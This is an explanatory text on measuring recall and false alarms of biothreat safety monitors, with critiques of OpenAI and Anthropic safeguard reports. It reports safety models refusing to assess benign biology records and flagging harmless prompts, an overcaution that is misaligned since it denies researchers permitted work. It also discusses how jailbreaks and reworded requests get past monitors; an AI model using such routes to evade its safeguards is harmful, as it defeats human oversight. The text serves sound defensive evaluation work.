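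An operator who uses ordinary traffic as the benign set should check it for threats. If 1 item in 1,000 is a threat, 10,000 items contain about ten. These hardly matter with a budget of 1%, which allows 100 flags. A budget of 0.1% allows only ten flags, so the threats could use up all of them and push the threshold far too high.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for guards against harmful requests in general, using 10,000 benign prompts from real conversations to meet false-alarm budgets. The table shows recall on 105 indirectly worded harmful requests that a language model had answered. It compares the released Qwen3Guard with a version that Karne trained further on harmful and harmless requests, each in several wordings. The last two rows give false alarms on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

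| False alarms allowed on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, unmodified guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Recall, fine-tuned guard | 47% | 81% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| XSTest false alarms, unmodified guard | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| XSTest false alarms, fine-tuned guard | 0.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 46.1% |

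Raising the budget from 1% to 10% nearly triples the unmodified guard's recall. But the fine-tuned guard catches more at 1% than the unmodified one does at 10%, so the unmodified guard's main weakness on these requests is its ranking.

The XSTest rows show that a false-alarm budget holds only for prompts like those in the calibration split. With 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. It still does better than the unmodified guard when false alarms are measured on XSTest, with 89% recall at a 9.4% false-alarm rate, compared with 68% at 11.2%. For a biothreat detector, the operator should set a separate budget for benign items close to the boundary, because researchers who work on pathogens will send many of them.

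To meet a recall target, the tester sets the threshold from the calibration threats instead. With 100 threats and a target of 95%, the tester should use the 96th-highest threat score, because the 95th-highest gives an expected recall on new threats of 95/101, or 94.1%. This rule suits an operator who has to guarantee a certain recall, but it doesn't limit false alarms. Khan's random forest needed a false-alarm rate of 51% to reach 95% recall on the grouped split.

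A cost ratio weighs the two errors against each other. The cut-off derived earlier from the costs of a miss and a false alarm requires calibrated scores. The tester can avoid that requirement by calculating the expected cost per item at each candidate threshold and choosing the lowest:

cost = p × miss rate × c_miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × c_FA.

Here p is the expected prevalence in use, and the two error rates come from the calibration split.

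Operators who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can look at how many false alarms each extra catch adds. Suppose that Karne's recall figures held for traffic in which 1 prompt in 1,000 is a threat. In a million prompts, raising the unmodified guard's false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would catch 210 more threats and add 9,990 false alarms, or about 48 per extra threat caught. Going from 2% to 5% would add about 176 per extra threat, and going from 5% to 10% about 830. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore stop at 2%. With the fine-tuned guard, the same operator should stop at 1%, because so few threats remain to catch.

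### A bound on the miss rate

Taking the 96th score instead of the 95th is a simple case of conformal risk control, a method for choosing a setting with a guaranteed limit on the average error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the guarantee for any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Misses qualify, because lowering the threshold never turns a caught threat into a missed one.

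For a detector, the rule is to choose the highest threshold at which

(missed calibration threats + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration threats and α is the highest acceptable miss rate.

Suppose the rule allows m misses among n calibration threats, so the threshold equals the (m + 1)th-lowest calibration score. The detector misses a new threat only if the threat scores below this threshold, which would put it among the m + 1 lowest of all n + 1 threats. If the new threat is equally likely to take any place in the order, the probability of a miss is at most (m + 1) / (n + 1).

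With n calibration threats, the bound can't go below 1 / (n + 1), even if there are no misses. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 threats, since 1/20 is 5%. With 18, the bound is 5.3%, and only a threshold that flags everything is sure to meet the target. A 1% target needs 99 threats, and a 0.1% target needs 999. BioTIER has 398 threat prompts, so setting half aside for calibration couldn't support a target below 0.5%.

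The guarantee is an average over possible calibration splits, so the threshold from any one split can have a higher miss rate. With 19 calibration threats and no misses, there is a 38% chance that the detector's true miss rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. To be 95% confident that one particular threshold misses no more than 5% of threats, the tester needs 59 calibration threats with no misses.

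Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation on images of gut polyps, with a target of 10% missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the method missed 9.87% of pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% on some splits.

The cost rule doesn't have the same guarantee, because total cost can fall and then rise as the threshold goes down. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases. If the tester chooses from a fixed list of k thresholds, the excess over the target is on the order of √(log k / n), where n is the number of calibration items. A short list and a large calibration split keep the excess small.

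### CRC-Screen and new toxin families

*CRC-Screen* (May 2026) applies conformal risk control to sequence screening, with 200 proteins that Swiss-Prot tags as toxins and 400 other proteins. The screener combines three scores:

- the overlap of short amino-acid stretches with known toxins
- a hazard rating by five language models
- the similarity of the protein's description to descriptions of known toxins.

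The language models and the description score use the protein's name, organism, keywords and stated function, not its sequence.

The developer held out ten families in turn, including pit vipers, scorpions, cone snails and sea anemones. Each test contained all the sampled toxins from one family and twice as many benign proteins. The remaining families supplied the training data and 51 to 58 calibration toxins. With a 5% target, a calibration set of that size allows exactly one miss, so the developer set the threshold at the second-lowest calibration toxin score.

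Across the ten tests, the screener missed none of 138 toxins and flagged 1 of 276 benign proteins. With sequence overlap alone, the same procedure flagged every benign protein. A detector that can't rank new threats above benign items can still meet a miss-rate target by flagging everything, so conformal risk control doesn't replace the check on ranking.

The paper calls sequence overlap mildly harmful because adding it to the other two scores raised the average false-alarm rate from 0% to 0.5%. That increase comes from one benign protein wrongly flagged in one test, which is far too little evidence for the claim.

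The near-perfect result may also come from labels leaking into the input. A protein counts as a threat if Swiss-Prot gives it the keyword "Toxin", and the language models and the description score both receive the keyword list. The paper doesn't mention removing that keyword. The instructions to the language models also set a minimum score of 0.5 for proteins explicitly annotated as toxins. The screener may therefore have relied on the label instead of detecting the hazard, and someone trying to order a toxin is unlikely to supply that label. Repeating the test without the keyword or similar words in the other fields would show how much the result depends on them.

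Even without a leak, the 5% bound wouldn't apply to new families. The proof assumes that new threats and calibration threats are exchangeable, as if they had been randomly split from one pool, and holding out a family breaks this assumption. *CRC-Screen* therefore adds an estimate of how much the scores differ between calibration and test, which raises the ceiling on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. The paper describes the estimate as a coarse approximation, so those ceilings aren't firm. Calculating it also requires scores from the new family, which aren't available for a threat that nobody has seen.

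The paper concludes that a shortage of calibration data, not of algorithms, limits what a screener can certify. That is true of the 1 / (n + 1) term, but the difference between families adds 19 to 44 points to the ceiling, and more toxins from familiar families wouldn't necessarily reduce that difference.

The test results are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the 138 toxins were independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 2%. But they come from only ten families, and success on all ten is compatible with the screener failing on up to 26% of new families.

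Exchangeability is even harder to justify when attackers can look for requests or sequences unlike anything in the calibration split. For a prompt guard, the bound covers only threats that resemble the experts' prompts, and an attacker may word a request differently. Related calibration items, such as prompts from one template, also weaken the bound.

Label errors can also shift the threshold a lot, since one or two low-scoring threats determine it. If the lowest-scoring "threat" is really a benign item, the threshold may be far too low and cause far too many false alarms. Independent labels from two experts therefore matter even more for calibration threats than for other items.

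### Choosing the threshold on the test set

A tester who chooses the threshold on the test set will usually report recall that is too high for the stated false-alarm rate. Suppose the test set has 100 benign items and the tester wants the highest recall at 1% false alarms. The best threshold is just above the second-highest benign score, where the detector flags exactly one benign item. A new benign item has 2 chances in 101 of scoring above that second-highest score, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 2%. The tester therefore reports recall at about 2% false alarms as if it were recall at 1%. Karne's unmodified guard has 24% recall at 1% false alarms and 45% at 2%, and the fine-tuned guard has 89% and 95%.

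This bias would be negligible with 10,000 benign items, but expert-labelled biothreat benchmarks are much smaller. The bias gets worse if you choose a separate threshold for each theme, or the policy wording with the best test result, because each choice fits chance features of the test items.

Trying every threshold on the test set is reasonable when the aim is to rule a detector out, because choosing the best one afterwards can only make the detector look better. At its best threshold in LatchBio's test, Shieldstral classified 40 of 73 items correctly, the same number as accepting everything.

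### Freezing the threshold

The tester can avoid this bias by fixing the threshold before running the detector on any test item.

1. Divide the labelled items into a calibration split and a test set, keeping related items together.
2. Write down the rule, its number and the plan if no threshold qualifies. Xin's advance commitment to report failure, instead of lowering the 90% target for duplicate matching, is a good model.
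3. Fix everything else that affects the verdicts, including the detector's version, the policy wording, the number of runs and the treatment of refusals or broken outputs.
4. Run the detector on the calibration split, calculate the threshold and record it without rounding. Rounding a threshold of 0.004 to 0.00 would flag every item.
5. Give the record to someone outside the team, or publish a hash of it, so that others can check that nobody changed it later.
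6. Run the test once and keep the threshold, whatever the result.

The false-alarm rate on the test set will rarely match the budget exactly. With 300 benign items and a true rate of 1%, 0 to 6 false alarms would be normal. Moving the threshold to bring the rate back to 1% would make the test set a second calibration split.

A new version of the detector needs a new threshold. The tester can reuse the same calibration split if the developer hasn't trained on it. The test set is harder to reuse, because a developer who has seen its results may have changed the detector to fit them. Holding back some test items for later versions avoids this but leaves fewer threats for the first test.

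## Reporting recall so that others can use it

The tester has to report the result in a form that other people can use. An operator given only a recall of 93% can't work out how many false alarms to expect, and a buyer given only that figure can't tell whether it applies to the version on sale.

### A minimum report

The table below gives a minimum report for the invented detector from the first section. The version number and labelling details are also invented. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

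| Entry | Invented detector | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Version 1.2; sees the prompt only, with no written policy | Another version or instruction can change every score |
| Threats and labels | Requests to block for the general public; two experts per item, a third for disputes | Recall applies only to this definition and is only as good as the labels |
| Items | 200 threats, 800 benign, 20 uncertain (left out) | A percentage alone can hide a very small test |
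| Result at the default threshold, 0.5 | 120 of 200 threats: 60.0% (53.1–66.5%). 4 of 800 benign items: 0.5% (0.2–1.3%) | Many users never change the default |
| Result at the chosen threshold, 0.05 | 186 of 200 threats: 93.0% (88.6–95.8%). 16 of 800 benign items: 2.0% (1.2–3.2%) | Readers can compare detectors at similar false-alarm rates |
| Rule for choosing 0.05 | Highest recall within 2% false alarms on the calibration split, fixed before the test | A threshold chosen on the test set makes recall look too high |
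| AUC | 0.96 | Shows how well the detector ranks items at any threshold |
| Recall by category at 0.05 | Familiar threats 180 of 180; unfamiliar threats 6 of 20 | A good average can hide a weak category |
| Overlap with training data | 60 threats share source papers: recall 98.3% on those, 90.7% on the rest | Recall on related items may not carry over to new ones |
| Refusals and errors | None | The rule for counting them can change recall several-fold |

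The overlap entry is a summary, and the full source-overlap table should accompany it.

The two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. The threat is certain to have the higher score in 147,264 of the 160,000 pairs. In another 12,248 pairs, both items fall in the same band. Counting these as ties, worth half a pair each, gives an AUC of (147,264 + 6,124) / 160,000 = 0.96. A tester who has the individual scores can calculate the AUC exactly and publish the whole curve of recall against false-alarm rate. An operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or 5% can read the recall at that rate from the curve.

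A file with one line per item is even better, because anyone can recalculate the results from it. Each line gives an identifier, cluster, category, label and score, but no text or sequence. *BioFirewall* comes with similar files for its sequence classifier, containing labels, database identifiers, clusters and the numbers that the classifier uses to represent each protein. These files include no toxin sequences, but they were enough to reproduce a recall of 72.0% and an AUC of 0.988 on 844 proteins.

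Reports should give the number of false alarms as well as the rate, because only certain rates are possible on a small test. The classifier's test has 362 benign proteins, so each false alarm adds 0.28 percentage points and a rate of exactly 1% is impossible. Recall is 71.0% with three false alarms (0.8%) and 72.0% with four (1.1%). Choosing between them hardly matters here, but with only 100 benign proteins each false alarm would add a full percentage point.

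The detector's version can matter far more. DeepSeek-v4-flash, one of the language models that *BioFirewall* compares with its classifier, flagged 78% of the toxins for which it returned a verdict. The figure was 0% in an earlier measurement. The models behind the service had changed since then, but only a summary of the earlier measurement survives, so the cause isn't certain. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so the report should state how many times the tester ran each item.

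### Refusals and missing answers

How refusals are counted can change a result greatly. In the *BioFirewall* test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 of the 482 toxin records and flagged 32 of the other 114. Of the 362 benign records, it declined to assess 24 and flagged 5.

| Treatment of refusals | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 32 of 114 (28.1%) | 5 of 338 (1.5%) |
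| Count them as flags | 400 of 482 (83.0%) | 29 of 362 (8.0%) |
| Count them as passes | 32 of 482 (6.6%) | 5 of 362 (1.4%) |

The lowest recall applies if an ordering system lets a sequence through whenever the model gives no verdict. The highest applies if the system holds the order for a person to check. Recall calculated without the refusals doesn't describe any real system, because an operator has to do something with every order. It also covers an unusual subset, since Opus declined 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the benign records.

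Claude Sonnet 5 has the same 83% recall as Opus when refusals count as flags, but its false-alarm rate is 38%, against 8% for Opus. A refusal from Opus is therefore much better evidence that a record is a toxin, but it doesn't show that Opus recognised the hazard in the sequence. *BioFirewall* treats a refusal as a policy response that is correlated with hazard, which seems right. Opus is a worse screener than the sequence classifier, which catches 98.8% of the toxins at the same 8.0% false-alarm rate.

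Technical failures need a separate count, because the tester can often rerun them. In a smaller test with 100 toxins and 100 benign proteins, the researchers captured no response from DeepSeek for 65 of the 200 proteins. Its recall was 78% on the toxins with a response, but 54% if toxins without one count as missed.

A model may reject a sequence because of an error unrelated to hazard. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected one benign protein because it treated the letters B and Z as invalid, although both are standard symbols for ambiguous amino acids. *BioFirewall* counts this as a false alarm under its fixed rule but also reports the cause, so readers can see that the model's false-alarm rate for hazard judgements was zero.

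### Intervals for recall

Another benchmark of the same size and kind would contain different threats and give a slightly different recall. A confidence interval shows how large that variation could be. The Wilson interval works well for percentages from small samples. If the detector flags x of n threats, p = x / n and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

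In LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 8 of 33 threats, so its recall, p, is 0.242. The middle of the 95% Wilson interval is (0.242 + 0.058) / 1.116 = 0.269, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0803 / 1.116 = 0.141. The interval runs from about 13% to 41%. A second guard that caught 12 of 33 threats in a similar test wouldn't be clearly better.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which breaks down when the detector catches everything. For 100 of 100 threats, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. But a detector with a true miss rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of catching 100 independent threats in a row (0.97 to the power of 100). To find the highest miss rate m that is compatible with no misses at 95% confidence, the tester solves

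(1 − m)^100 = 0.05,

which gives m = 2.95%. The Wilson interval allows a slightly higher miss rate, 3.7%, because it divides the 5% between both ends.

For larger samples, the limit after zero misses is about 3/n. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 independent threats with no misses, more than seven times as many as BioTIER contains. By the same calculation, a detector that flags none of 100 benign items could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

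Intervals for single categories are usually wide but can be informative. The invented detector caught 6 of 20 unfamiliar threats, which gives an interval for recall of 15% to 52%. For familiar threats, the lower limit is 98%. Twenty threats are too few to measure recall precisely, but the difference between the two categories is much too large to be chance.

These intervals account only for chance in which items were selected, not for labelling errors. If 10% of the items labelled as threats are benign, a larger benchmark narrows the interval around the wrong recall value.

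### Why related items need cluster resampling

The Wilson formula assumes that items are independent, but items in a biothreat benchmark often are not. A detector that misses one prompt from a template will probably miss others from the same template, so a second miss adds little information.

*BioFirewall* has an extreme example of test items that are not independent. Its complete screening system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. If the plans were independent, the rate of wrongful refusals would be at most 1.03% with 95% confidence. But the plans come from only three templates, and 280 of them are the same plan to switch off a gene, with a different gene name each time. Counting each template as one independent unit raises the upper limit to 63.2%. The paper reports both limits. The first is clearly too low, and the second is probably too high, because changing the gene does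 test part of the system.

For most benchmarks, a cluster bootstrap gives a more realistic interval:

1. Group related items into clusters, using the same relations as for a grouped split.
2. Draw clusters at random until there are as many as in the original test, returning each one before the next draw. Some clusters will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate recall on all the threats in the clusters drawn.
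4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole clusters lets an entire toxin family drop out of a draw or count twice, which better approximates what would happen if the benchmark's writers had started from other families. Resampling individual items would keep some members of every large cluster in almost every draw, so recall would vary too little.

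When refusals count as flags, Opus catches 400 of 482 toxins (83%). The Wilson interval is 79–86%, while the cluster bootstrap in *BioFirewall* gives 73–89%, about two and a half times as wide. The 482 related toxins therefore provide about as much information about recall as 80 independent ones.

A tester can estimate the effect before writing a benchmark. If every cluster has m items and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ,

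effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If the 200 invented threats came from 20 templates with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. The interval around 93% would then be about 80–98%, compared with 89–96% in the minimum report. Another 100 prompts would raise the effective number to about 55 if they came from ten new templates, but only to about 38 if they were spread evenly across the existing 20.

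The bootstrap fails when the detector catches every threat, because every draw then gives 100% recall. In that case, the tester should use the calculation for zero misses, with the number of clusters in place of the number of items. The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

A threshold fixed before the test should stay the same in every draw. If the tester reads recall at 1% false alarms from the test's own curve, each draw needs a new threshold, because the benign items also change from draw to draw. *BioFirewall* did this for a variant of its classifier and reported a recall of 54%, with an interval from 2% to 91%. Only about four benign proteins determined the threshold, so replacing one or two could change it a lot.

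### From the benchmark to real traffic

An operator has to recalculate precision for real traffic. Suppose that 1 item in 10,000 is a threat. A million items then contain 100 threats and 999,900 benign items. If the invented detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it produces these results:

| Per million items | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 60 | 93 |
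| Threats missed | 40 | 7 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 0.46% |

Precision at 0.05 is about a tenth of the 4.4% calculated earlier for 1 threat in 1,000, because there are a tenth as many threats and almost the same number of false alarms.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 catches 33 more threats and adds about 15,000 false alarms, or roughly 450 for each extra threat. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the work rises from about 170 hours to 670 hours per million items. That may be acceptable to a DNA provider with a few thousand orders a month, but a company running a chatbot with millions of daily users would have to block flagged items automatically or use a second detector to narrow them down.

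At 93% recall and this prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to be much lower, about 0.009% (1 benign item in 11,000), for half the flags to be real threats. A benchmark with 800 benign items is too small to show whether a detector meets that standard.

It can't predict the workload accurately either. The interval for the false-alarm rate at 0.5 runs from 0.2% to 1.3%, or about 1,900 to 12,800 false alarms per million items. The actual number may be even lower if the benchmark deliberately includes many benign items near the boundary.

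Operators can measure the false-alarm rate on their own traffic without expert labels. If 1 item in 10,000 is a threat, threats can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of items that the detector flags, so that share is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. With 100,000 independent items and a true rate of 0.5%, the estimate would usually fall between 0.46% and 0.54%.

If about one item in 10,000 is a threat, experts would have to read about two million items of ordinary traffic to find 200 threats for measuring recall. An expert-labelled benchmark is therefore most useful for measuring recall, while ordinary traffic is better for measuring false alarms.

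Nobody knows the prevalence of biothreats among prompts or DNA orders, and it probably differs between services. A report should therefore give both recall and the false-alarm rate, so that readers can calculate precision for whatever prevalence they consider realistic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have published recall figures for their biological safeguards, but with only some of the entries in the minimum report. The table shows what each company provided alongside its figures, which come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), GPT-5 card (August 2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic's report describes classifiers that check users' requests and the models' responses.

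| Detector and test | Share caught | Labels | Threshold | False alarms | Threat items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology classifier | 96.0% | Synthetic | Chosen for at least 95% recall; no value | Precision only: 73.7% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Biology experts | Not given | Precision only: 64.7% | Not given |
| GPT-5, jailbreaks from outside testers | 58 of 60 | Scoring rubrics, then a review by OpenAI | Not given | Not given | 60, from 6 groups |
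| GPT-5.6, six new proxy tasks | 93.5% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, disguised biology questions | 99.7% | Questions that Anthropic classifies as harmful | Not given | Not given | 10,000, from 25 questions |
| Anthropic, attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% | Rubric for the amount of harmful detail | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent has the best labels, because the biology experts who assigned them also compared their standards. But the number of threats isn't reported, so readers can't judge how uncertain the 83.8% recall is. The 95% interval would be about 76–90% with 100 independent threats and 81–86% with 1,000. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. The monitor raised about 46 false alarms per 100 threats, which would be a rate of 46% if the set had as many benign items as threats, and 11% if it had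 four times as many. The missing threshold may matter less, since this kind of monitor may not have one.

The biology classifier's recall of 96.0% partly reflects how OpenAI chose the threshold. OpenAI required a recall of at least 95%, apparently on the same data it used for the published figure, so a result just above 95% was to be expected. The precision of 73.7% is more informative because the test imitated real traffic. About a quarter of the conversations the classifier flagged weren't about biology, which is harmless in a first stage because a flag only leads to another check.

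Neither figure is the recall of the whole system. A threat that the biology classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor. Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but the classifier probably recognises dangerous biology at a different rate from biology in general, so the true recall could be higher or lower. Testing the two stages together on the expert-labelled threats would measure it directly.

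The GPT-5 card repeats both ChatGPT agent figures because OpenAI used the same monitors and didn't retest them, so it doesn't add a second measurement of either. Reusing the figure is reasonable for the classifier, but less so for the reasoning monitor, which now had to judge answers from a different model.

The card contains one new result for the monitor. Outside testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get biological weapons content from GPT-5 and submitted 277 reports of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided the other two weren't really harmful.

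Recall is 96.7% with the original labels and 100% after that review. Reviewing only the misses can't lower recall, and OpenAI doesn't describe a blind check of the 58 hits. Even if the review was right, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 5% only if the 58 examples were independent threats. They fall into six groups, and zero failures among six independent jailbreak methods is compatible with the monitor failing on up to 39% of new methods.

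Other testing of GPT-5 suggests this uncertainty is real. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of the safeguards, and OpenAI said it was patching the jailbreak. The institute had more information about the monitor than an ordinary attacker would have.

The 93.5% in the GPT-5.6 card is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes it as early recall on "key prompts" that red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) used for six tasks related to new kinds of threat. It is valuable because the tasks go beyond familiar pathogens. But if there were few key prompts, or most came from one task, the figure could change a lot as OpenAI adds more. The card also gives no false-alarm rate for the 94.8% overall recall in its larger monitor test.

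### Anthropic's 10,000 examples

Anthropic's 99.7% comes from a test of 10,000 examples, which would make it by far the most precise figure if the examples were independent. But Anthropic made them by applying known jailbreak techniques to only 25 biology questions. An example counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

The 0.3% that got through is about 30 examples, and their distribution across techniques matters more than their number. Suppose the set had 400 techniques, each applied once to all 25 questions. If one technique worked on every question, it would cause only 25 misses and lower the block rate by 0.25 percentage points. That technique would be a universal jailbreak, the kind of attack that Anthropic worries about most. Thirty misses spread over 30 techniques that each worked once would be far less serious. Reporting the highest success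 rate of any technique would distinguish these cases without describing the technique.

The clusters in this test also overlap, because each example belongs to one question and one technique. Resampling only the questions would not account for the possibility that a technique succeeds on every question. The tester should resample both and report the number of each.

Anthropic compared two versions of its classifiers on the same bug-bounty attacks. The older version blocked 93.1% and the release candidate 98.3%, so the miss rate fell by about three-quarters. The comparison is more useful than either figure alone, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the release candidate on any of those attacks.

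Anthropic also reports that the classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP items and 72.3% of items from the Virology Capabilities Test. Those percentages don't measure recall. Both tests leave out the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic didn't expect or want to block everything in them. Some of the blocks may be correct and others false alarms, but nobody has labelled them.

The only false-alarm rates in the Anthropic report come from a separate experiment, in which Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier jailbreaks and tested it on later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. On the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Publishing both changes lets readers weigh the drop in successful attacks against the rise in false alarms. But these rates weren't measured on the classifiers in the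 table, and difficult biology questions will cause more false alarms than ordinary traffic.

### Reasons for withholding details

Both companies give security reasons for withholding information. OpenAI says its public account summarises an internal report that includes information useful to attackers. Anthropic removed material that could help attackers, along with proprietary information and preliminary analyses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept its scenarios for new biological threats private because the scenarios might be hazardous, but it shared them with selected outside organisations.

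The argument for withholding details is strongest for recall by category and for examples of missed threats, which could show an attacker what to ask or how to word it. An exact threshold is mainly useful to someone who can see the detector's scores, for example by running a stolen copy. Users of a hosted service normally see only whether it blocked a request.

Security is a weak reason to withhold the number of test items, the confidence interval or the overall false-alarm rate. Knowing that a test had 300 threats instead of 3,000 doesn't help anyone get past a monitor, and an attacker can estimate the false-alarm rate by sending harmless questions. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep that rate private, since customers could use it to compare products, but it is the figure legitimate biologists need most.

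OpenAI already publishes some of this information for other tests. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks, including biological ones, and says that half the prompts came from an attacking model it hadn't used to generate training data. That test covers the model without its production safeguards, but publishing the same two details for a monitor would be just as safe.

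Outside reviewers can check the more sensitive entries. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to the monitor's design, biological content policy and written reasoning. A reviewer with similar access could also check the category results, the threshold and the overlap with training data, and then publish which checks the detector passed.
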